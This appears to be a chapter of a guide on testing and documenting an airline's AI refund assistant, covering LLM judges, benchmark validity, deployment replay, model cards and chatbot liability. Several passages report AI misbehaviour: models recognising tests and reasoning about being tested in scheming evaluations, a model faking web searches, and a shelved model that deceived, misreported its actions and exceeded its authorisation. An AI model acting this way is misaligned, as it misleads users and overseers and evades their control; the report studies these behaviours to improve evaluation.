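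The judge makes the estimate worse because nearly all answers are good, so a small error in the 5% figure has a large effect. According to a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, a judge that catches 80% of bad answers improves on the staff's labels only if it wrongly flags fewer than about 1.8% of good ones. None of the seven judges they tested on a benchmark of users' preferences was accurate enough to beat human labels alone, though one was on an easier benchmark.

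The correction can also become unstable if the judge is weak. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this happens when the number the correction divides by is small. If a judge caught 30% of bad answers and wrongly flagged 20% of good ones, each one-point rise in the share of answers flagged would raise the estimated failure rate by ten points.

The original judge is still useful for finding bad answers. About 40% of the answers it flags are bad, compared with 4% of all answers, so staff would find about 80 bad answers by reading 200 flagged ones, but only about eight by reading 200 picked at random.

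The judge's error rates may change when the airline moves the assistant to a new model. Suppose the new model belongs to the judge's own family, and the judge now catches only 60% of bad answers and wrongly flags 3% of good ones. If the assistant still fails 4% of the time, the share of answers the judge flags falls to 5.3%, and the old correction gives a failure rate of 0.4%. The team would think it had eliminated nine in ten failures when the failure rate had not changed. It therefore needs fresh labels after every change to the assistant's model. The provider may also update the judge's model without notice, so the team should regularly rerun the judge on answers that staff have already labelled to check whether its grades have changed.

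### Testing a judge for a particular job

How accurate the judge has to be depends on what it is used for. If it only chooses conversations for staff to read, 960 false alarms a day do little harm, because staff read as many conversations as they have time for. If it blocks replies before customers see them, the same false alarms would hold up 960 good answers. If it compares two versions of the assistant, its error rates need to be about the same for both.

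The airline should set the required catch rate and false-alarm rate before it tests the judge. With 100 bad answers, it could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about eight percentage points. At a 4% failure rate, finding 100 bad answers would mean labelling about 2,500 answers, which would take about 125 hours. Planting known faults in good answers is quicker, but planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones, so the test should include both.

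The airline also needs a separate result for each kind of fault. A judge that catches 95% of wrong amounts and 35% of missing deadlines would catch 80% of faults overall if three-quarters were wrong amounts and the rest were missing deadlines. If the two staff members who label the answers agree on tone barely more often than chance, testing the judge on tone is pointless until the airline has decided what a good tone is.

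## Whether results before release predict performance in use

Even a perfect grader would only show how well the refund assistant did on the test. Suppose 94% of its rulings were right on the test, but refund staff find that only 89% are right after launch. The gap could come from the choice of test cases, what the test measured, how customers use the assistant, or something that changed after the test. The model may also have behaved differently because it recognised the test.

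### Test cases unlike real ones

The simplest explanation is a different mix of questions. Suppose 80% of the test cases are simple ones, which the assistant gets right 98% of the time, and 20% are complicated ones, which it gets right 80% of the time. Its score is about 94%. If half of all real questions are complicated, its accuracy in use will be 89%, although it does exactly as well on each kind of question as it did in the test. The airline can correct for this by weighting each kind by how common it is in real use:

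expected accuracy = Σ (share of real conversations × accuracy in the test)

The correction works only for the kinds of question in the test. It also assumes that the test's complicated cases are as hard as customers' complicated questions, which is doubtful if an engineer wrote the cases.

### Benchmarks that measure something else

A benchmark may also measure something other than what its name suggests. Suppose the airline chooses a model for its high score on a "customer service" benchmark made up of multiple-choice questions about shop policies. The benchmark mostly measures whether a model can pick the right answer from four options, but customers ask questions without listing possible answers. Such a benchmark has low *construct validity*, the degree to which a score is evidence of the ability it is supposed to measure.

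In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks meet this standard. They searched 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, narrowed them to 445 that introduced a benchmark, and had 29 experts answer the same questions about each one.

| What the benchmark's designers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
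| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some test items at random | 17.1% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested, such as that of "harmlessness", which people understand in different ways. The designers used only data that was easy to get in 12.3% of cases, and partly relied on such data in another 27.0%. This can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. For example, a maths exam taken without calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

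The reviewers had to use judgement, and agreement between two reviewers rating the same paper was only moderate (0.52 after correction for chance). The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not the tests that companies write for their own products. Its main limitation here is that it examined how designers built their benchmarks, not whether the scores predicted anything. A benchmark with artificial tasks might still rank models in the right order, but few designers had tested whether theirs did.

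### Good answers that don't help people

Testers usually give the assistant all the facts it needs. A test case might read, "I cancelled my flexible €300 ticket 30 hours before departure. What do I get back?" A customer is more likely to write, "can't fly tomorrow, money back?"

A later version of *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a randomised University of Oxford study of 1,298 members of the public. Participants worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of one of three language models and others in a control group. They had to identify conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The models did well on the scenarios when tested without users, but people who used them chose the right kind of care no more often than the control group and were worse at identifying the relevant conditions.

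Participants often left out information the model needed or had trouble using its suggestions. A test of the model alone would miss both problems, because the test supplies all the information and counts a correct suggestion as a success whether or not anyone acts on it.

Participants judged invented cases, and people who are actually ill might give more detail or ask more questions. But medical training doesn't seem to remove the problem. The same paper describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which access to a language model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well by itself.

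The losses add up in the refund assistant too. Suppose it is right 97% of the time when customers supply all the facts and half the time when they don't. If 80% of customers supply them, its overall accuracy is about 88%. If one in ten customers who get the right answer then misunderstands it, only about 79% of all customers end up knowing what they are owed.

To measure this before launch, the airline could give 100 customers an invented booking and a reason for cancelling, let them use the assistant, and ask what refund they expect. Another 100 would get the same cases but only the policy pages. If both groups did equally well, the assistant would be no better than the policy pages at helping customers understand their refunds, whatever its test score.

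### What changes after the test

An accurate test result can be out of date a month later. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI tracked how often GPT-5 models misbehaved in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. They sorted misbehaviour into categories, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. In a typical category, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed when the next model replaced it. OpenAI also edited the models' standing instructions during this period, so users may not have caused the variation. Whatever the cause, a single figure from before release can't describe a rate that varies this much.

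### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell a test from real use, it may behave better in the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to pick out the tests from records of its own conversations and test runs. It labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The clues were mostly in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

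A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests of whether a model would scheme (pursue its own aims while hiding them), GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was being tested in 26.8% of runs. It did so in 0.018% of real conversations, and never in the tests of coding and maths ability. These figures don't show how much this reasoning changed its behaviour. Recognising a test probably distorts results more when the test is of honesty or obedience than when it is of whether the assistant can subtract a €50 fee, since a model has little to gain by acting differently in the second kind.

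The airline can remove the most obvious clues. Its test cases should use customers' own wording, spelling mistakes included, and invented bookings should have realistic names rather than ones like "TEST01".

### What companies report

Surveys by the technology news outlet VentureBeat suggest that many companies have shipped an AI agent or a feature built on a language model that passed internal tests and later failed in production. Kota (2026), in *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows*, reports that usually roughly 42% to 52% of enterprises that test before release had done so within 12 months.

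The June 2026 survey in *The agent evaluation gap* (VentureBeat, 2026) had 157 respondents. Half had seen such a failure reach customers, and a quarter had seen it more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint (29%) was that results matched real-world outcomes poorly. In August, 61% of those who tested reported a customer-facing failure (Plumb, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, 2026), which is above Kota's range. With samples this small, chance alone could produce a difference of about 11 points between June and August.

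The October survey is harder to reconcile with the others. Kota reports that 42% of respondents who tested had seen failures that testing missed, but only about half of those failures reached customers. If that means about 21% of these companies had a customer-facing failure, the share fell by two-thirds in two months. A change in the questions or the respondents seems more likely to explain the drop than a sudden improvement in testing.

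The respondents were VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, not a random sample of companies. People who have had a failure may be keener to answer a survey about reliability. The June survey covered companies with at least 100 employees, and *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, which summarises its results, advises treating them as "directional, not precise".

Even a perfect sample wouldn't make 50% the failure rate of tested products. The surveys count companies with at least one failure, so a company that ships more products has more chances to be counted. Suppose every company ships 20 features a year, and each feature that passes its tests has a 3% chance of failing in front of customers. The share of companies with at least one failure is

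1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

In this example, 97% of the features that passed also worked in use, yet the result falls within Kota's range. The surveys also leave out the faulty products that tests kept from customers. They are good evidence that passing an internal test doesn't guarantee a product will work in use, but they can't show how well test scores predict failure rates.

### Replaying real conversations

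The best evidence that tests can predict behaviour in use comes from the same OpenAI researchers, who turned recent conversations into a test. OpenAI calls the method Deployment Simulation. It has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have a model judge count each kind of misbehaviour, and use the rates as a forecast.
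4. After release, run the same judge on the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

The airline could do this with last week's conversations whenever it changes the assistant. The method resembles a shadow deployment, but it uses stored messages, so the team can finish the test before connecting the new version to live traffic.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the production data they were predicting, although they had updated the method after the model's release. Across three releases, the forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. With a fivefold error, the actual rate for a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 replies might be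 as low as 2 or as high as 50.

The researchers also compared the method with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a test built from real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparisons where the actual rate changed by at least half, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 12 times. The challenging prompts did so seven times, about what chance would produce. This comparison makes replay look somewhat more useful than it would be in practice, because the researchers picked out the large changes afterwards, and a team deciding on a release doesn't know which rates will change most.

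Replay did less well against a simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The researchers had registered a prediction that replay would beat this forecast, and it did for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to its predecessor's, so assuming no change was often accurate. If the airline makes a small edit to its instructions, last month's failure rate may be as good a forecast as a replay. Replay is more useful when a change has a large effect, such as when a new model starts inventing exceptions to the refund rules.

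The largest forecasting error concerned a behaviour called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums and then acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the test system and the live one. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They say they have since fixed the likely main cause.

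Replay also reduces the problem of test recognition. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones. But the method has other limits:

- Like a shadow deployment, it can't show whether users understand the new replies, so it would have missed the problem in the Oxford study.
- The same judge grades both sets of conversations. If the judge overlooks a fault, the forecast and the actual rate can agree and both be far too low.
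- A disaster that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.
- The new model can't be allowed to use live tools, so something has to stand in for them.

As part of their work on the problem with tools, the researchers had a language model imitate the replies of coding tools in about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using the company's programming agent. Another model was given pairs of records, one real and one imitated, and had to choose the real one. At first, it picked the imitation only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the imitator the original conversation, the program's files, past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The airline's task is easier because a fake booking system only has to return a stored record and log any attempt to change it.

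A team launching its first version has no conversations of its own to replay. Outside testers have the same problem, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could help them. Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on these conversations were right 63.9% of the time about which of two models would misbehave more, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecast rates of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own recent data. The airline's old emails might be similarly useful for a first launch, but customers write differently to a person than to a chatbot.

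All of this evidence comes from one company's study of its own models, and outsiders can't check the production rates. OpenAI did publish a failed hypothesis and a 21-fold error, which makes the favourable results more believable. The study measured misbehaviour rather than wrong answers in general, so nobody knows whether replay would forecast a refund assistant's error rate equally well.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

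On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. In *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, Ray (2026) quotes the verdict of Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, and reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what users had asked for without checking with them.

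*OpenAI暂缓新模型发布，安全成为头部厂商核心优先级* (吕, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes two tests on which OpenAI's delayed new model had got worse. The model didn't always state accurately what actions it had taken, and it sometimes continued a task beyond its authorisation and tried to use outside tools or services. The same change may have made the model more capable. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that it had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against its unauthorised behaviour. A test that only counted completed tasks might have favoured the new model.

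OpenAI had already required models to pass some of its tests before they could be used. Its safety overview for the earlier GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that a model had to pass before staff could use it internally. In 2025, by contrast, the company released the over-flattering GPT-4o update despite its experts' doubts.

The decision shows that test results can stop a release even when a company has a strong commercial reason to go ahead. We can't tell whether the tests correctly predicted how the model would behave in use, because GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public and there is no field failure rate to compare with the results. OpenAI may have prevented serious harm, or the model might have behaved better with ordinary users than in the tests. Stopping was probably right in either case, because a delay does much less harm than an agent that exceeds its authority.

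### Which tests predict best, and how to find out

On the available evidence, tests built from a product's own recent conversations best predict how it will behave in use, followed by tests built from other people's conversations. Sets of deliberately difficult prompts poorly predict how often a behaviour will occur in use, but they are still needed to find serious failures that a random sample would miss. None of these tests can replace a trial with real users for finding out whether people end up better off.

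This ranking depends heavily on one study. A better study would cover many applications. Before release, each team would register its test results with an outside body, along with the version tested, a definition of failure and a forecast of the failure rate. After release, experts who hadn't seen the forecasts would judge a random sample of live conversations by the same definition. For an application that fails in 2% of conversations, a sample of 1,000 would measure the rate to within about 0.9 percentage points. The researchers could then compare the forecasts from reference cases, simulation, replay and user trials with the observed failure rate, and check whether any of them predicted that rate better than the previous version's failure rate did.

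The precision of the estimate also depends on the number of applications. If test scores and field results had a correlation of 0.5 across 30 applications, the 95% interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73, so the tests could be nearly useless or quite good at predicting field results. With 100 applications, the interval would narrow to between 0.34 and 0.63. Experts would need 5,000 hours to judge 1,000 conversations from each of 100 applications, at three minutes per conversation. Singapore's sandbox could supply some of the applications, but it had covered only 30 by May 2026 and keeps their results confidential.

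The study would also have to include versions that failed their tests. If every company releases only versions that score above 95%, the released versions will all have similar scores, and those scores will seem to predict little about performance in use, even if the tests correctly identified the bad versions. Companies can't give customers a version they consider unsafe, but for something like a refund assistant, they could run the rejected version as a shadow deployment and have the same experts judge its replies.

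## What a statement of intended use and limits does for users and testers

A tester cannot know how to score the refund assistant until the airline has stated its intended use. Suppose the tester asks the assistant 1,000 questions. It answers 891 of 900 questions about ordinary bookings correctly, but only 60 of 100 about group bookings, which have their own rules. If the airline offers the assistant for both, the score is 95%. If the airline offers it only for ordinary bookings, the tester can leave out the group questions, which makes the score 99%, or keep them in to check that the assistant passes them to staff. In that last case the score is 89%, because the assistant answered all the group questions itself, so even the 60 correct answers count as failures.

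*Article 3* of the EU's AI Act likewise defines an AI system's performance as its ability to achieve its intended purpose. That purpose depends on sales material as well as technical documents, so a company can't advertise an assistant for every travel question and then define its purpose as answering only questions about refunds.

A general model has no single purpose because its developer sells it to airlines, law firms and schools. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, notes that intended purpose is a concept typical of product safety law and fits such systems awkwardly. The deployer has to decide what the model is for, though the developer can measure how well it reasons or writes.

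### Four kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | The model's developer | Intended uses and users, test results, known weaknesses |
| System card | The developer | Tests of a model together with its safeguards, usually before a major release |
| Usage policy | The developer | Uses that the developer allows, restricts or forbids |
| Instructions for use | The supplier of a high-risk system under the AI Act | What the deployer needs to know to run the system properly |

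*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages. The card's section on intended use covers the main uses, the main users, and out-of-scope uses. The out-of-scope part is modelled on warning labels for food and toys, and the paper's examples include "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also recommends reporting results separately for different groups of people. Its sample card describes a program that detects smiles in photos. When the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. The card also rules out using the program to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photos judged only what the faces looked like.

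*Building Trust* (2024) suggests that cards should explain how to use a model as well as who should use it and for what. It also proposes a scope statement, which lists known problems that the model's producer doesn't intend to fix.

Instructions for use are the most demanding of the four. According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, they must include:

- the intended purpose;
- the accuracy that the deployer can expect, the metrics behind it, and any known circumstances that could change it;
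- foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse;
- where appropriate, how well the system works for particular groups of people;
- measures for human oversight;
- maintenance, software updates and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

In return, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, use the instructions to monitor it, and generally keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that following the instructions could create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities.

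None of this is binding yet for most systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the duties apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from 2 December 2027. The refund assistant probably isn't high-risk, but the airline can still use the list as a template.

### A statement for the refund assistant

The airline's statement could fit on half a page:

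1. Users: passengers who booked on the airline's own website or app.
2. Tasks: the assistant explains whether a ticket is refundable and how much the passenger gets back, and opens a claim if the passenger confirms.
3. Languages: English, French and German.
4. Sources: the current refund policy and the passenger's own booking.
5. Excluded: group bookings, tickets from travel agents, and compensation for delays.
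6. Failure rates: in November 2026, refund staff found 20 wrong rulings in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations (2%, with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 3.1%). In a separate sample of 100 conversations about infants' tickets, they found six (6%, with an interval of 2.2% to 12.6%).
7. Handover: the assistant passes the conversation to staff if the passenger asks for a person or mentions a death, if it finds no relevant policy passage, or if the refund is above €1,000.
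8. Version: assistant version 14, 1 December 2026, with a fixed model version. The statement lapses when the airline changes the model, the instructions or the policy pages.

Each line gives the team something to test, something to watch and, usually, something to show the customer.

| Line | Test before release | Signal in use | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Questions about travel agents' tickets | Share of customers without a direct booking | "For bookings made with us" |
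| Tasks | Reference cases for amounts, and a check that no claim opens without consent | Rulings that staff overturn | A summary of the claim and a button to confirm it |
| Languages | The same questions in all three languages | Failure rate in each language | A menu with three choices |
| Sources | Change a fee in a test copy of the policy and see if the answer changes | Answers with no supporting passage | A link to the passage |
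| Excluded | Excluded questions, which should all go to staff | Excluded questions that the assistant answered | The contact details of the right team |
| Failure rates | Replayed conversations, with a separate result for infants | Daily review of a random sample | A note on infants' tickets, with the fee table |
| Handover | Conversations that just meet each condition, and others that just miss it | Requests for a person that the assistant ignored | A button to reach a person |
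| Version | The release gate compares the statement with the version about to go live | An alert if the two differ | The date of the last update |

The team has to test whether the assistant passes excluded subjects to staff and whether it handles the rest itself. If 5% of the airline's 20,000 daily conversations concern excluded subjects, an assistant that passes 90% of those 1,000 to staff still answers 100 a day that it shouldn't. If it also passes on 3% of the other 19,000 by mistake, staff get 570 conversations a day that it could have handled.

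The airline could also improve its figures by excluding questions the assistant handles poorly. Excluding group bookings raised the score in the first example from 95% to 99% without any change to the assistant. The statement should therefore give the share of customers whose questions it excludes, because those customers still need an answer.

### Where the information gets lost

A developer knows much more about its model than the AI Act requires it to tell the companies that build on it. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer to document its testing and evaluation results and give this documentation to regulators on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum this information must cover, including the model's intended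 tasks, usage policy, licence, accepted formats and some information about its data, but not error rates. Developers of most free, open-source models are exempt from both duties.

Information about a known weakness can fail to reach the customer. Suppose the developer's tests show more errors in Polish than in English, and it reports this deep in a long system card. The vendor that builds the refund assistant lists Polish among 40 supported languages in its brochure. The airline reads the brochure, launches in Poland, and puts "AI can make mistakes" under the chat window. A Polish customer has no way to learn that the assistant is less reliable in Polish. The airline could have found out by asking the vendor for results in each language, or by running its own questions in Polish.

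The law doesn't require much more of the last step. According to the European Commission, suppliers have had to design interactive systems since 2 August 2026 so that people know they are dealing with AI, but knowing this doesn't tell anyone which answers to check.

Information also has to go back to the developer, since the airline sees failures that the developer can't. For high-risk systems, the Act requires deployers to report serious incidents. Other reporting depends on contracts and goodwill.

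### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 kinds of information. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three years, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

Developers disclosed more about their rules than about their results. All 13 developers published their terms of use, a change log, and the uses they allow and forbid. Twelve of them published tests of what their model can do, but only two released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests. Only four had tested for risks before release and published the results at release. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, and such overlap can inflate a score. Six didn't publish a procedure for numbering and retiring versions.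 That omission makes it harder for a deployer to know which model a document describes.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures aren't comparable because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged, and scored some companies for the first time. A better sign of declining openness is that only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) also reports that voluntary commitments and new laws increasingly focus on private disclosure.

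The index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the product is good or the information is correct. Scores also depend on how much effort companies make, as the average rose by nearly ten points after they had a chance to respond to their first scores.

Model cards for freely available models also have gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. More than 90% described the model's architecture and how its makers measured its performance, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. *Learning From the Best* (2026) found content on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 cards for popular models.

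A much larger study, *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), used software to compile inventories of models on the same platform. Across 97,940 records, the section for model-card information was on average only 19.5% complete. The software may have missed facts that cards give in ordinary sentences, so the real gaps are probably smaller.

A full card doesn't guarantee a good model either. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) compared documentation with measured performance for 500 models and found that some models with thorough cards performed well and others didn't. The airline should still test a model, using its card to decide what to test.

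### Whether warnings change what people do

Most customers will never open the airline's statement, so they will learn about the chatbot's limits from notices in the chat window. These notices should lead people to check wrong answers without making them distrust correct ones, but experiments suggest this is hard.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, asked 400 people to answer two difficult questions from a law school entrance test and to estimate the number of chickpeas in one photographed jar and jellybeans in another. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice. For others, the researchers highlighted the words for which the model's uncertainty was high, or gave hints towards the answer without stating it.

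These measures generally made people follow less advice, whether it was good or bad. Only the disclaimer helped people distinguish good advice from bad, and only on the law school questions. The study is a fair test of how the measures affect people who have already tried to solve the problem themselves, but most airline customers haven't.

Other experiments give little more support to general warnings:

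- In *Interacting with fallible AI*, an instruction to be sceptical and check every piece of advice helped in one of four experiments.
- *But it sounded confident* tested medical advice from a chatbot. Disclaimers had mixed effects on people's willingness to get a second opinion. Whether the advice was accurate affected their trust much more.
- In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), AI disclaimers didn't substantially reduce trust. Some people took them as a sign of honesty, and one felt more confident because the AI seemed to know its limits.

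Explaining why AI makes mistakes may not help much either. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* compared a bare disclaimer with a warning that gave reasons, such as biased training data. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), research on such warnings found that they made people more sceptical of AI in general without significantly reducing the influence of a particular false claim.

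Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 studies and found that general warnings, which are among the easiest measures for a company to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects. Citing sources worked better, probably because it makes an answer easier to check. Explanations could make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail looked promising, and in one experiment they helped people catch errors on three different tasks. But few of the studies examined a company's own chatbot in real use, so the airline would have to test its notices itself.

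A specific warning can also catch more errors than a general one, with fewer calls to staff. Suppose the assistant has 20,000 customers a day, and a general warning leads 5% of them to phone and check, whether or not their answer is right. Staff get 1,000 calls, of which about 20 concern a wrong answer. Suppose also that 5% of conversations are about infants' tickets and 6% of those answers are wrong. A warning shown only to these customers reaches 1,000 people, 60 of whom have a wrong answer. If half of the 1,000 phone, staff get 500 calls and catch about 30 errors.

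### Stale documents and disclaimers

Critics object that such documents go out of date. Mitchell and colleagues expected this and wanted an updated card with each release. In their example, the first version of a program that detects toxic comments did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". The fifth version treated such words much more evenly, so a card for the first would mislead anyone using the fifth.

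Version numbers solve only part of this problem, because the provider can change a rented model without notice. They also create work. If the airline edits its instructions every week, its statement lapses every week, and one person needs more than a week to review another 1,000 conversations. A practical compromise is to rerun the automated tests after every change and label the failure rate with the version and month it comes from.

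The statement can also link to live results. If staff review 200 random conversations a day, they will have 6,000 after a month, enough to measure a 2% failure rate to within about 0.35 percentage points. The airline should keep dated copies of the page so that a customer or auditor can see what it said when the assistant gave a particular answer. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a language model to draft the card, including out-of-scope uses and suggested alternatives. That could keep facts such as version numbers up to date, but someone at the airline still has to decide which questions to exclude.

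A more serious criticism is that companies write these documents to protect themselves. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024) found that the card for the model Falcon-180B lists production use "without adequate assessment of risks and mitigation" as out of scope. A deployer learns from this that it should do its own assessment, but not what the model does badly. Bertuzzi reported that some suppliers of general-purpose systems were excluding high-risk uses in their policies to reduce their exposure to regulation.

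CEE Legal Matters describes a hypothetical case in which Microsoft forbids using its Copilot assistant to filter job applications, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The company could then become the supplier of a high-risk system under the AI Act without realising it. The ban does little to protect applicants if the software still ranks their CVs when asked.

The best solution is to build the limits into the product, which protects even customers who never read the statement. The booking tool can count the passengers on a ticket and send group bookings to staff before the model writes anything. Ordinary code can also enforce the €1,000 limit. A tester can then check each limit directly.

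The airline can't do this for every line, because the assistant can't identify which 6% of its answers about infants are wrong. Sending all 1,000 of these conversations to staff would take about 50 hours a day and prevent about 60 wrong answers. Until the team fixes the fault, the airline could show the infant fee table beside the answer. This would take almost no effort but would only help customers who read the table.

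## Who is liable when a tested system fails

In November 2026, the airline's reviewers found that the refund assistant was wrong in six of 100 conversations about infants' tickets. A passenger who loses money because of a wrong answer could use that figure in court as evidence that the airline knew about the fault. The airline could use the same reviews to show that it looked for faults and warned people about them. How much either argument helps depends on the kind of claim.

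### Four kinds of claim

| Claim | What the passenger has to show | Where the airline's records come in |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The airline took less care than it should have, and this caused a loss | Tests and reviews show how much care it took and what it knew |
| Misrepresentation | The airline made a misleading statement, and the passenger reasonably relied on it and lost by it | The trace shows what the assistant told the passenger, and notices affect how far it was reasonable to rely on it |
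| Contract | The airline broke a promise | A stated use or accuracy can become part of the promise, and test results show whether the airline kept it |
| Product liability | A defective product caused harm, for example through its design or inadequate warnings | Tests can show that a safer design was available, and the intended use helps to establish what safety people could expect |

The details differ between countries, and a passenger can often bring several claims at once.

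In negligence, the question is how much care was reasonable. US courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose a wrong answer about an infant's ticket costs the passenger €30. At a failure rate of 6%, the expected loss is €1.80 per conversation. If staff cost €40 an hour and take three minutes, handing the conversation to them costs €2, so the airline could argue that it didn't have to. Showing the fee table beside the answer costs almost nothing, and the airline would struggle to explain why it hadn't done that.

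The airline knows the 6% figure only because it reviewed the conversations. If it hadn't, it couldn't do this calculation, but a court might find it careless for not reviewing them.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's mistake is a misrepresentation case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024). Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares on 11 November 2022, the day Moffatt's grandmother died. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by filling in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't give the discount after travel.

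Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto for C$794.98 and back for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said on the phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and spent months exchanging emails with the airline. In February 2023, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. They still couldn't agree, so Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

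Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

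The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on its website. Rivers answered that Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its tariff, but that defence failed because it never gave the tribunal a copy.

Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees, a total of C$812.02. The damages should have been C$20 higher, because Rivers made two C$10 errors in adding up the fares and taxes.

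Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and the ruling mentions no evidence that anyone had tested it. Records of regular tests against the policy pages would at least have been relevant to whether the airline took reasonable care. Even with those records, the airline might have lost, because a bereavement fare is an obvious case to include and a single reference case could have caught the contradiction between the chatbot's answer and the airline's own page.

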